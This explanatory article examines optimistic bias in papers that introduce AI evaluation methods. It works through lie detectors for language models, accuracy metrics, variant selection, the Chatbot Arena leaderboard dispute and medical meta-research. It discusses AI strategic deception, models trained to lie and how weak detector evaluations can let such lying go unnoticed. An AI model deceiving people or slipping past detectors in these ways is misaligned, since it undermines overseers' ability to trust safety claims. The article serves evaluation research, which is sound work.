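# Optimistic reporting of new AI evaluation methods, and what independent re-tests show

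## What counts as reporting an evaluation method too favourably?

An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring some property of an AI system or its output. Examples include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), lie detectors for language models, and language models that grade another model's answers. Researchers usually present a new method in a paper (the "introducing paper") that also compares it with older ones, and they usually report that it works well and beats the others. Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency for introducing papers to report better results than unbiased tests of the same method would give. Researchers in medicine and bioinformatics have tried to measure this bias in their own fields.

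Automated evaluations, in which software (often a language model) grades the responses, are increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

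An argument that a model is safe sometimes relies on the accuracy of an evaluation method. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss detectors for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts by an AI system to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. A developer could run such a detector during safety tests or after release and investigate whatever sets it off, but it is harder to know what to conclude when nothing does. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they add a moderately useful signal to a wider audit, from a strong hope, that they support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95 per cent probability". An exaggerated accuracy figure would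 do limited harm in the wider audit, but it could invalidate a claim of the second kind, which depends entirely on how rarely the detector misses a lie.

### Measuring a detector's accuracy

Suppose a detector classifies 200 answers from a language model, 100 honest and 100 lies, and gets 90 of each right.

| | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the answer | 90 | 10 |
| Detector does not flag it | 10 | 90 |

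The true-positive rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 10 per cent. Medical papers tend to give specificity instead, the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag, here 90 per cent. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector gets right, is misleading when real cases are rare. Given 10 lies and 990 honest answers, a detector that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.90 for the detector in the table and 0.5, the same as chance, for the detector that never flags anything.

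*The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) proposes a single number for comparing medical tests, the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). It is the odds of a positive result among real cases divided by the odds among non-cases. In the table, the odds of a flag are 90 to 10 (9) among the lies and 10 to 90 (1/9) among the honest answers, so the DOR is 81. A DOR of 1 means that the test does not discriminate at all, and there is no upper limit. The DOR rises steeply as a test nears perfect accuracy. A detector that got 95 of each group right would have a DOR of 361, and one that got 99 of each right would have a DOR of 9,801. Dividing the DOR in one group of studies by the DOR in another gives a relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR), which medical researchers use to measure bias.

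Glas and colleagues point out that two tests with the same DOR can make very different errors. A detector that catches only half the lies but flags just 1.2 per cent of honest answers also has a DOR of about 81, and its balanced accuracy is 0.74.

Many detectors output a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms, and the table shows the detector's performance at only one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds by measuring the area under a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. That area equals the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

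A detector can score every lie above every honest answer and still miss every lie at a given threshold. If every lie scores 0.4 and every honest answer scores 0.2, the AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Two papers can therefore report correct numbers for the same detector and give very different impressions of it, if one reports AUROC and the other reports balanced accuracy.

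### Where the labels come from

All these figures depend on knowing which answers were lies. The reference standard is the source of the labels that researchers take as true. In medicine it is usually the best available way of deciding whether a patient has the condition. Glas and colleagues, for example, cite a study that checked scans for the spread of ovarian cancer against what surgeons and pathologists found. Every disagreement with the reference standard counts as an error in the test. But reference standards are rarely free of error, as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, and their errors can raise or lower the test's measured accuracy. If 10 of the 100 answers labelled as lies were honest, a flawless detector would flag only the other 90, and its measured true-positive rate would be 90 per cent. A detector whose errors matched those in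 the labels, perhaps because both depended on the same clue, would score 100 per cent.

The problem is fairly mild for a mathematics benchmark, which has an answer key (though answer keys contain errors too). It is severe for tests of lying, because a model that states a falsehood may believe it or may be playing a role assigned by the prompt. Smith and colleagues argue that distinguishing these cases from strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that researchers currently lack examples they could label with confidence.

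Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can test methods of detecting it. For most families, they found limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly lying about. They then trained their own model organisms and verified the beliefs by checking the models' written-out reasoning. They acknowledge that this favoured the one detector that reads the same reasoning. In both original results and re-tests, doubtful labels can make a poor detector look good or a good one look as if it had failed.

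### Chance, inflated scores and inflated leads

Suppose a second team tries the detector from the table on 200 fresh answers and it gets 85 of each group right. The DOR has dropped from 81 to 32, but this alone doesn't show that the first paper exaggerated. The formula from Glas and colleagues gives a standard error for the natural logarithm of the first DOR of the square root of 1/90 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/90, or about 0.47. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 81 is therefore roughly 32 to 204. The second DOR also has sampling error, and two samples of this size would differ by this much or more about 13 per cent of the time even if the detector and the kind of answers stayed the same.

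Pavlou and colleagues distinguish imprecision, where random errors go in both directions and even out over many repetitions, from bias, which pushes every estimate the same way and so does not even out. One disappointing re-test is therefore weak evidence of optimistic bias, but a long run of mostly disappointing re-tests is much stronger evidence. Better statistics help only with random error. NIST has used data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how to quantify the uncertainty in scores more precisely, but an estimate with a narrower error bar can still be biased.

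When chance is not the explanation, it still matters which number was too high. In this invented example, the paper introducing a new method compares it with an old one, and other researchers later test both on harder material.

| Balanced accuracy | Old method | New method | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing paper | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Re-test | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The paper's scores for both methods were too high, perhaps because the test set was too easy, but the new method was still the better of the two in the re-test.

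| Balanced accuracy | Old method | New method | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing paper | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Re-test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Here the paper overstated the new method's lead, because the old method's score fell a little on the new material and the new method's fell three times as much. A lead can also disappear even if the new method's score doesn't fall. If the second team tuned the old method properly and it also reached 0.90, the paper would have reported the new method's accuracy correctly but been wrong about whether anyone should switch to it.

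Which error is worse depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone choosing between two detectors mainly needs the reported lead to be right. Someone using a detector to argue that a model is safe needs the score itself to be right, because a detector can beat a poor alternative and still not be good enough to support that argument.

Whether a new method's lead survives a re-test can also depend on the measure. In the first table, the new method's lead in balanced accuracy is the same in the introducing paper and the re-test. But if each method makes as many errors on lies as on honest answers, the old method's DOR falls from 16 to about 3.4 and the new method's falls from 81 to about 9, so the new method's DOR goes from five times the old one's to 2.6 times. An easy test set can understate a new method's lead. If both methods score 0.99 on it, any real lead is nearly invisible, and harder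 material might widen the gap.

### Reproduction, replication and neutral comparison

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to check the reported numbers. It is good at catching accidental errors. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a lie-detecting probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and reported a true-positive rate of at least 96 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues re-examined that work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the true-positive rate to 73.2 per cent.

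The difference is large for anyone who is reassured when the probe does not flag an answer. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent in both cases. The chance that an unflagged answer is a lie is then under half a per cent using the original figure, but nearly 3 per cent using the corrected one.

However, published results are often impossible to reproduce. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for data-analysis papers with public code that would regenerate the published results, and most candidates failed. Even a successful reproduction is only modest support for the claim, because repeating the test doesn't correct for a test set that was too easy.

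Replication means testing the original claim again with new data, models or code, and it can show that a result does not carry over. For instance, Cooney and colleagues found that several detectors did well when a prompt told the model to lie, but much worse on models that had learned to lie in training. A result can fail to carry over even if every reported figure was correct. The first result may have been lucky, or the claim may have been broader than its evidence. The new test may also cover cases that the original paper made no claims about, and readers need to compare the two designs to tell.

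A neutral comparison is one whose authors developed none of the methods compared. It can show that a method's reported lead depended on the original authors' choices, such as the data sets, the competing methods and their settings, or the scoring rule. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, ask for somewhat more: the comparison should be the paper's main purpose, the authors should be reasonably neutral, and they should choose the criteria, methods and data rationally. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) adds that the authors should ideally be equally experienced with every method they compare.

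A study can be neutral about some methods and not others. Cooney and colleagues test older lie detectors that they did not develop and a new probe of their own, so their paper is a neutral comparison for the older detectors and an introducing paper for the probe. The results for the older detectors still call for some care, because authors busy with a new method may give older ones less attention and so underestimate them, as Boulesteix and colleagues warn.

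Nießl and colleagues combined these checks. They took pairs of methods for the same task, reproduced each paper's results, and then evaluated each method using the study design from the other paper. Three of the four methods did worse under the other design. The team changed the data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria separately, and attributed the drop mainly to the data sets.

### Why winning in the introducing paper does not prove bias

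New methods usually beat existing ones in the papers that introduce them. Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed 55 papers from 2010 to 2012 that compared classification algorithms on real data. None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method concluded that it did worse than existing methods. Five of the 12 that only compared existing methods named no clear winner.

This looks suspicious, perhaps rightly, but Nießl and colleagues point out that we would expect the same thing from continuous scientific progress. People design new methods to fix the faults of old ones, and they should succeed fairly often.

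*Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) notes that authors have trouble publishing a new method that fails to beat its rivals. Suppose 100 teams each develop a method, 40 of the methods are better than earlier ones, and only those 40 teams publish. Every paper introducing a method then reports a real improvement. This example assumes that the teams can tell without error which methods are better. If chance affects their comparisons, some methods that only looked better also get published, and the published leads become too large on average.

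The rate at which new methods win in their own papers cannot distinguish progress from bias. Neutral comparisons of the same pairs of methods can begin to separate the two. If new methods were no better than old ones, they should win about half of these comparisons. A neutral win rate above one half is evidence of progress, and a still higher rate in the introducing papers is evidence of optimistic bias as well. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) applied this design to one class of methods in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* and found signs of both progress and bias. However, counting wins cannot detect a test set that inflates the old and new methods' scores equally, because the same method still wins.

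## How do inflated results arise without dishonesty?

A team developing a new lie detector has to decide which version of it to publish, which models and prompts to test it on, which older detectors to compare it with and how carefully to tune those. These decisions often have no agreed right answer. If what the team knows about the results influences them, the published comparison will tend to favour the new detector even though every number in it is correct.

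Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, argues that this kind of bias requires information about the results to influence researchers' decisions and the paper to leave readers unaware of it. Experiments that demonstrate the bias usually introduce it on purpose, but Sauer thinks researchers in practice mostly do so unconsciously, because people tend to resolve ambiguity in favour of what they hope for. This can happen in ordinary situations, such as when a page limit forces authors to leave out some results or when they have to decide how to score a competing method that crashed. Developers also test a method informally and change it many times before any formal comparison, usually without documenting the versions they abandon.

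### Reporting the best of several variants

Suppose a team tests k equally good variants of a detector. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest score is probably too high by chance. On average, it exceeds the variant's true value by s times the expected maximum of k standard normal variables.

| Variants tried (k) | Expected maximum of k standard normals | Inflation in AUROC if s = 0.02 |
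|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.045 |

An s of 0.02 is realistic because it is roughly the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 measured on 100 lies and 100 honest answers. The inflation grows slowly with k, the number of variants. Going from one variant to five adds slightly more inflation than going from five to 50.

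Reporting the best of several scores biases the result upward even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* for independent scores from any distribution with a finite mean and some spread. If a single score falls below x with probability F, all k scores fall below x with probability F to the power k, which is smaller than F whenever F is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score.

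In practice, teams usually test all their variants on the same answers, so an unusually easy set of answers raises every score. Suppose each variant's error has standard deviation s and any two errors have correlation r. Each error then has a shared part with variance rs² and an independent part with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages zero. Only the independent part contributes to the inflation, which is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). With ten variants and s = 0.02, a correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation to about 0.015, and 0.99 reduces it to 0.003. Testing ten small tweaks to one detector therefore inflates the best score much less than testing ten quite different detectors.

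Even slight inflation can make a new method appear to beat an old one. If ten variants of the new method are only as good as the old method, and all eleven have errors of the same size and the same correlation with each other, each is equally likely to score highest. The chance that one of the new variants beats the old method and all the others is therefore ten in eleven. Correlation makes the winning margin smaller but doesn't change these odds.

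Trying variants is also how methods improve, so some of the gain may be real. Suppose the true AUROCs of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score about 0.044 above the average variant, and half of that lead is a real improvement. If the team tests the winner again on fresh answers, its expected lead drops to the correct figure of 0.022.

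### Choosing data sets, metrics and thresholds

The same arithmetic applies when authors choose which results to show. Suppose two equally good methods are compared on five data sets, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the methods on each data set then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, and one method's largest lead across the five will average 0.033. Choosing among metrics gives authors more chances to find a large lead, but fewer than the number of metrics suggests, because different metrics computed on the same answers tend to agree.

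Sauer lists less obvious choices, such as how to combine rankings from different data sets, how to treat missing results and which random seed to use. Authors can also change the question after seeing the results. If a detector works only on short answers, they can present it as a detector for short answers, which makes the favourable data sets look representative. The narrower claim may well be true, but confirming it requires new data, because the original data suggested it.

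Larger test sets do not solve this problem. A method's real performance can differ between data sets, so authors who report only the favourable ones can mislead readers even when each figure has almost no sampling error. Differences between data sets also mainly explained the drop that Nießl and colleagues found when they swapped study designs.

Choosing a detector's threshold on the test data is another form of selection. Balanced accuracy equals 0.5 plus half the gap between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. For a detector that outputs random numbers, the true gap is zero at every threshold. But on a test set of 100 lies and 100 honest answers, the largest gap across all thresholds averages about 0.08, so a team that picks the best threshold after seeing the results can expect a balanced accuracy of 0.54. With only ten lies and ten honest answers, it can expect 0.62. The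 inflation is smaller for a good detector and zero for one that separates the two groups perfectly. A small error in a threshold can matter a lot, as the correction to the lie-detecting probe in the previous section showed.

AUROC avoids this problem but doesn't prevent other kinds of selection. Probe developers must also choose which layer of the model the probe reads, and choosing the layer with the best AUROC on the test set is the same as reporting the best of several variants.

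### Giving the rivals less care

Under the earlier assumptions, if the new method gets ten tries and the old one gets one, the new method's score and its lead are both about 0.03 too high. If both methods get ten tries, both scores are too high by the same amount, so the lead is correct on average.

Tuning can also make a method better, so researchers who tune only their own detector overstate its lead even if its score is accurate. Sauer points out that they can benefit from this without seeing any results, because they can predict which method will win. She accepts some differences in treatment, since researchers are often more skilled with their own method, but objects to unequal effort beyond what that difference in skill explains.

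Debugging produces a similar asymmetry. Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, observe that researchers often accept a slightly poor result from a competing method when the cause is a technical fault, but would probably search stubbornly for the same fault in their own method. Testing on fresh data doesn't help, because the new test still uses the faulty version of the competing method.

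Authors may also leave out the strongest competing method. Jelizarow and colleagues give several innocent reasons for this: its software may need specialist knowledge, it may be slow to run, it may belong to a different family of methods, or earlier authors may have left it out too, so one omission can lead to more. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (Boulesteix, 2015) also warns against comparing a new method with obsolete versions of existing methods or with good methods run with poor settings.

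### Publishing only the wins

The published record can be biased even if every team runs a fair comparison. Suppose many teams each compare a new method with an equally good old one, using separate test sets and an s of 0.02 for each method. The measured difference again has a standard deviation of 0.028, and half the differences are positive. If journals publish only those, the average published lead is 0.028 × √(2/π), or about 0.023, although the true lead is zero. Half of that lead comes from good luck for the new methods and half from bad luck for the old ones, so the new methods' scores are only about 0.011 too high.

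A stricter filter exaggerates the published leads more. If the new methods are actually no better and journals publish only leads that are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (in a two-sided test), one comparison in 40 is published, and the average published lead is 0.066. The exaggeration is smaller when the new methods are better. With a true lead of 0.02 and a filter that removes only losses, the average published lead is 0.032.

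Authors know about this filter. Sauer cites a 2023 preprint by the developers of MBCdeg, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. They wrote that they had claimed high performance for it because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The final published version omitted that statement. Boulesteix puts much of the responsibility on editors and referees. She argues that authors will have to be somewhat over-optimistic as long as sound studies are rejected because the new method isn't vastly superior, and she suggests that those authors may include her own group.

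### Which numbers each mechanism distorts

The entries below describe what happens on average.

| Mechanism | New method's score | Older methods' scores | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several variants, or a threshold fitted on test data, for the new method only | too high | correct | too large |
| The same for every method | too high | too high | about right if all get equal treatment |
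| Data sets, metrics or subsets that favour the new method | usually too high | often too low | too large |
| Less tuning or debugging for the rivals | correct | too low | too large |
| Leaving out the strongest rival | correct | correct | too large |
| Publishing only wins | too high | too low | too large |
| A test set that is too easy for every method | too high | too high | too large or too small |

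Neglecting or omitting competing methods distorts only the comparison. Applying the same selection to every method makes the scores too high but leaves the ranking usable.

Sauer treats the flaw in the last row as separate from optimistic bias, because an easy test set does not systematically favour one method.

### A demonstration with a method that did not work

Jelizarow and colleagues deliberately applied several of these mechanisms to their own method, a classifier that predicts a patient's disease status or outcome from the activity of thousands of genes. Adding information from a database about which genes work together seemed promising but did not lower the error rate.

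The team had four public data sets with 22 to 286 patients each. They tried the original method and ten variants they had thought of during development, with twelve settings for selecting genes before classification (three statistical criteria combined with four numbers of genes). They estimated error rates by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of a data set and tests it on the rest.

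First they imitated a team that works with a single data set. For each data set, they picked the setting in which the original method had the lowest error, and then the variant that did best in that setting. On the smallest data set, which came from leukaemia patients, the original method's error ranged from 0.159 to 0.274 across the twelve settings. Picking the best setting and then the best variant reduced the error to 0.129.

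They compared these optimised versions with five existing methods on each of the four data sets, and the optimised version had the lower error in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The size of the lead depended heavily on which existing method it was compared with. On the leukaemia data, the lead was 0.017 over a close relative of the new method but 0.269 over a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. A paper that reported only that last comparison would have looked very impressive.

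Then they tested each optimised version on the three data sets not used to choose it. On the leukaemia data, the versions chosen on the other data sets had errors of 0.180, 0.221 and 0.274, compared with 0.129 for the version chosen on the leukaemia data itself. Averaged over the four data sets, the error was 0.14 for versions chosen on the same data and 0.19 for the others. The gap was widest on the smallest data set (0.096) and much narrower on the largest (0.022), which is consistent with chance causing a good part of it. Some of the gap may be real, since a version can suit one disease better than another.

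This was a deliberate and thorough search with one method on fairly small data sets. It shows that ordinary choices can make a failed idea look like a success, but it can't show how often authors make such choices or how much they typically gain from them. The study also comes from the same Munich research group as much of the theory. Boulesteix, an author of the study, later supervised Sauer's thesis.

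### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025 a similar argument broke out over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Chatbot Arena compares language models rather than evaluation methods, but reporting the best of many results inflates scores in the same way.

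Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing several unreleased models on the leaderboard and could choose which score to make public. They collected 5,864 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They also identified ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the team disclosed in the paper that some members had submitted models.

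The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they ran a small experiment with two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants.

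LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary variance unrelated to the real leaderboard. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It denied favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

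The identical copies had margins of error of roughly plus or minus 21 points. If those are 95 per cent intervals, s is about 11 points and, by the selection formula, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would need an s of about 65 points, six times as large. Noise in the votes can't plausibly produce that, so the variants would have to differ in quality, and then most of the gain would be real. The operators' estimate of 11 points implies an s of about 5, which is plausible if each variant collects more votes than Cohere's copies did. Inflation of between 10 and 20 points therefore seems more likely than 100. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52 per cent of votes, and a lead of 100 means 64 per cent.

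The overlapping intervals are a weaker defence. They show that the two copies' scores differed by no more than chance would allow, but picking the higher of two such scores creates the bias. Even a modest inflation can move a model past several others when the scores are this close together.

The operators are right that new votes reduce the bias. If a company collects 3,000 votes on each variant, picks the one with the highest score, and then collects another 3,000 votes on it, a score based on all 6,000 votes has half the original bias. The inflation is greatest when the model first appears on the leaderboard. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

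New votes cannot correct for a developer tailoring its model to the leaderboard. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version to the leaderboard as well.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such tailoring could achieve by training three copies of a model and varying the share of training data that came from the leaderboard. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the size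 of the gain on the real leaderboard remains unknown.

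## How do medicine and forensic psychology measure the bias?

Researchers who study medical tests have compared hundreds of published studies to try to measure how much study design affects reported accuracy across their field. Forensic psychologists have made similar comparisons for instruments that predict violence, and have also examined whether an instrument does better when its designers are among the study's authors.

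### Comparing studies of the same test

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of one question. Meta-epidemiology uses a collection of meta-analyses to find out whether studies with a particular feature tend to give higher or lower results. For medical tests, researchers start with meta-analyses that each cover many studies of one test. From every study they take the numbers of true and false positives and negatives and calculate the DOR. They also record features of the design, such as whether the doctors who made the final diagnosis already knew the test result. Then they fit a regression model. In its simplest form it is:

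ln DOR = α + βS + γX + error

α is the typical accuracy of the test, with a separate value for each meta-analysis. S describes how readily a study classifies a result as positive. The model includes S because some tests discriminate better at some thresholds than at others. X is 1 if the study has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient γ is the average difference in ln DOR between studies with and without the feature, so the RDOR is e^γ. In practice the model includes many features at once, so that the effect of one flaw isn't attributed to another that often accompanies it.

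Suppose studies of a blood test have an average DOR of 40 with a certain flaw and 20 without it, and studies of a scan average 150 and 100. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, and averaging them on the log scale gives an RDOR of about 1.7. The separate α for each test is essential because researchers might mostly use the flawed design for the scan and the sound design for the blood test. A direct comparison would then set 150 against 20, giving a ratio of 7.5, more than four times too high.

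The method is still observational. Nobody assigns flaws to studies at random, and the regression can adjust only for features that the researchers recorded.

### How much design flaws inflate accuracy

In 1999 one team applied this approach to 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. In 2006 a second team, co-led by someone who had worked on the first study, applied it to 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. For a test that seems 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific in a study with the flaw, the final column below uses each RDOR to show the sensitivity and specificity we would expect without it.

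| Feature of the study | Year | RDOR (95 per cent interval) | "90 per cent" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease and a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 84 |
| Different reference standards after positive and negative results | 1999 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 86 |
| No description of the criteria for the test | 1999 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.5) | 87 |
| No description of the population | 1999 | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) | 88 |
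| Reference standard interpreted with knowledge of the test result | 1999 | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 89 |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 80 |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 88 |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 88 |
| Patients selected because doctors had referred them for the test | 2006 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 93 |

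The first of these translations comes from dividing the apparent DOR of 81 by 3, which gives 27. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the odds of a correct result in each group are the square root of 27, or about 5.2 to 1, which is an accuracy of 84 per cent. The test makes 16 errors per 100 people instead of 10. The same RDOR takes more percentage points off the accuracy of a weaker test. A test that seems to get 70 per cent of each group right would really get 57 per cent, not far above chance, while one that seems to get 99 per cent right would still get 98.3 per cent.

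The large effect of separate control groups has a simple explanation. Severe cases are easier to detect than mild ones, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers seldom have the other complaints that cause false alarms, which raises specificity. A doctor using the test would face a harder mixture of early disease and similar-looking conditions. (A lie detector tested only on blatant lies and plainly honest answers would benefit in much the same way.)

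Using different reference standards for positive and negative results can also inflate the DOR, though the reason is less obvious. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, a test might catch 80 of the cases and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 healthy people, which gives a DOR of 36. Surgeons might then examine everyone with a positive result, while people with a negative result only get a check-up some months later. If the check-ups detect only 10 of the 20 missed cases, the other 10 count as healthy people whom the test correctly cleared. This flaw alone raises measured sensitivity from 80 to 89 per cent and roughly doubles the DOR, to about 73.

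The two studies found bias in the same direction for both of these flaws, but the 2006 study adds less support than its size suggests. Its estimate of 4.9 rests on five studies in two meta-analyses, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a sizeable underestimate of accuracy to a very large overestimate. The overestimation was severe in the meta-analysis of a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller in the one on a short questionnaire about alcohol dependence. For differing reference standards, it found DORs about 60 per cent higher on average, but the effect was not statistically significant.

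The 2006 intervals are wider even though the study included 269 more evaluations than the 1999 study. The 1999 analysis assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test, while the 2006 analysis allowed the effect to vary. The effects of some flaws, including separate control groups and differing reference standards, did vary considerably, so the 1999 intervals are probably too narrow. An RDOR of 3 is best read as a rough average, so dividing an individual test's DOR by 3 would not reliably correct it.

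Some departures from good practice lower a test's measured accuracy. Studies that selected patients because doctors had referred them for the test gave lower accuracy, perhaps because doctors never refer the clearest cases. Skipping eligible patients raises measured accuracy if their cases are complicated and lowers it if they are clear-cut. This may be why the 2006 study found an effect and the 1999 study found none on average.

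Almost all the studies had flaws. In 1999 only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of the team's quality criteria, and in 2006 only one of the 487 studies had no design deficiency. Many papers also left out basic details. The second team had to exclude two of its 15 planned features (dropouts and uninterpretable test results) because fewer than half the papers reported them. These gaps led researchers to write reporting guidelines for diagnostic studies.

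All these RDORs measure how much a study's design inflates a test's score. They imply an inflated lead only when a new test gets a more flattering design than the old one. Suppose two tests both have a true DOR of 27. One paper tries the new test on severe cases and healthy volunteers, and another tries the old test on ordinary patients. With an RDOR of 3, a reader comparing the papers would see a DOR of 81 for the new test and 27 for the old one.

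### Do designers report better results than other researchers?

Psychiatric hospitals, prisons and courts use risk assessment instruments to estimate whether someone will commit a crime, violent or otherwise. With an actuarial instrument, the assessor adds up weighted risk factors and looks up the total in a table. An instrument for structured clinical judgement lists factors to consider, but the clinician decides whether the final rating is low, moderate or high risk. Designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and their careers benefit if their instrument does well.

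Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, examined studies of three actuarial instruments for adult offenders. The correlation between risk scores and later offending averaged 0.37 in studies by the instruments' authors and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The difference remained significant when the initial validation studies were excluded, so unusually strong first results do not fully explain it.

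Two later analyses disagreed. In 2010, Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped to design two of the three instruments, reanalysed the research on those two. They added unpublished studies and removed studies with overlapping samples, neither of which Blair and colleagues had done, and found similar AUROCs in designers' and independent studies. In a 2008 doctoral thesis, *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, Guy also found similar AUROCs in the two groups of studies, both for actuarial instruments and for structured judgement.

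Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, criticised both analyses before presenting a larger one. (This Singh is not the one who led the Chatbot Arena study.) Harris and colleagues had reported no statistical test of the difference, and Guy had relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which do not show that two values are the same. Designers of well-known structured judgement instruments had also supervised Guy's thesis. These objections are fair, but they show only that the earlier analyses could have missed an effect. The objection that AUROCs are unsuitable for this kind of regression is weaker, because researchers can in principle run one on any estimate with a known standard error.

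Singh and colleagues gathered 104 samples from 83 studies of nine common risk-assessment instruments, covering 30,165 people, of whom 31 per cent went on to offend. About two-thirds of the data came directly from the original researchers. The main comparison counted people rated at moderate or high risk as positive. The average diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) was 6.22 (95 per cent interval 4.68 to 8.26) when one of the instrument's designers was among the study's authors and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) otherwise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, these ratios correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.71 and 0.64.

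Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the published statistics imply that 11 of those were in the main comparison. The regression gave a coefficient of 0.83 (standard error 0.36), which is an RDOR of 2.3 with an interval from about 1.1 to 4.6. The data therefore favour an authorship effect, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

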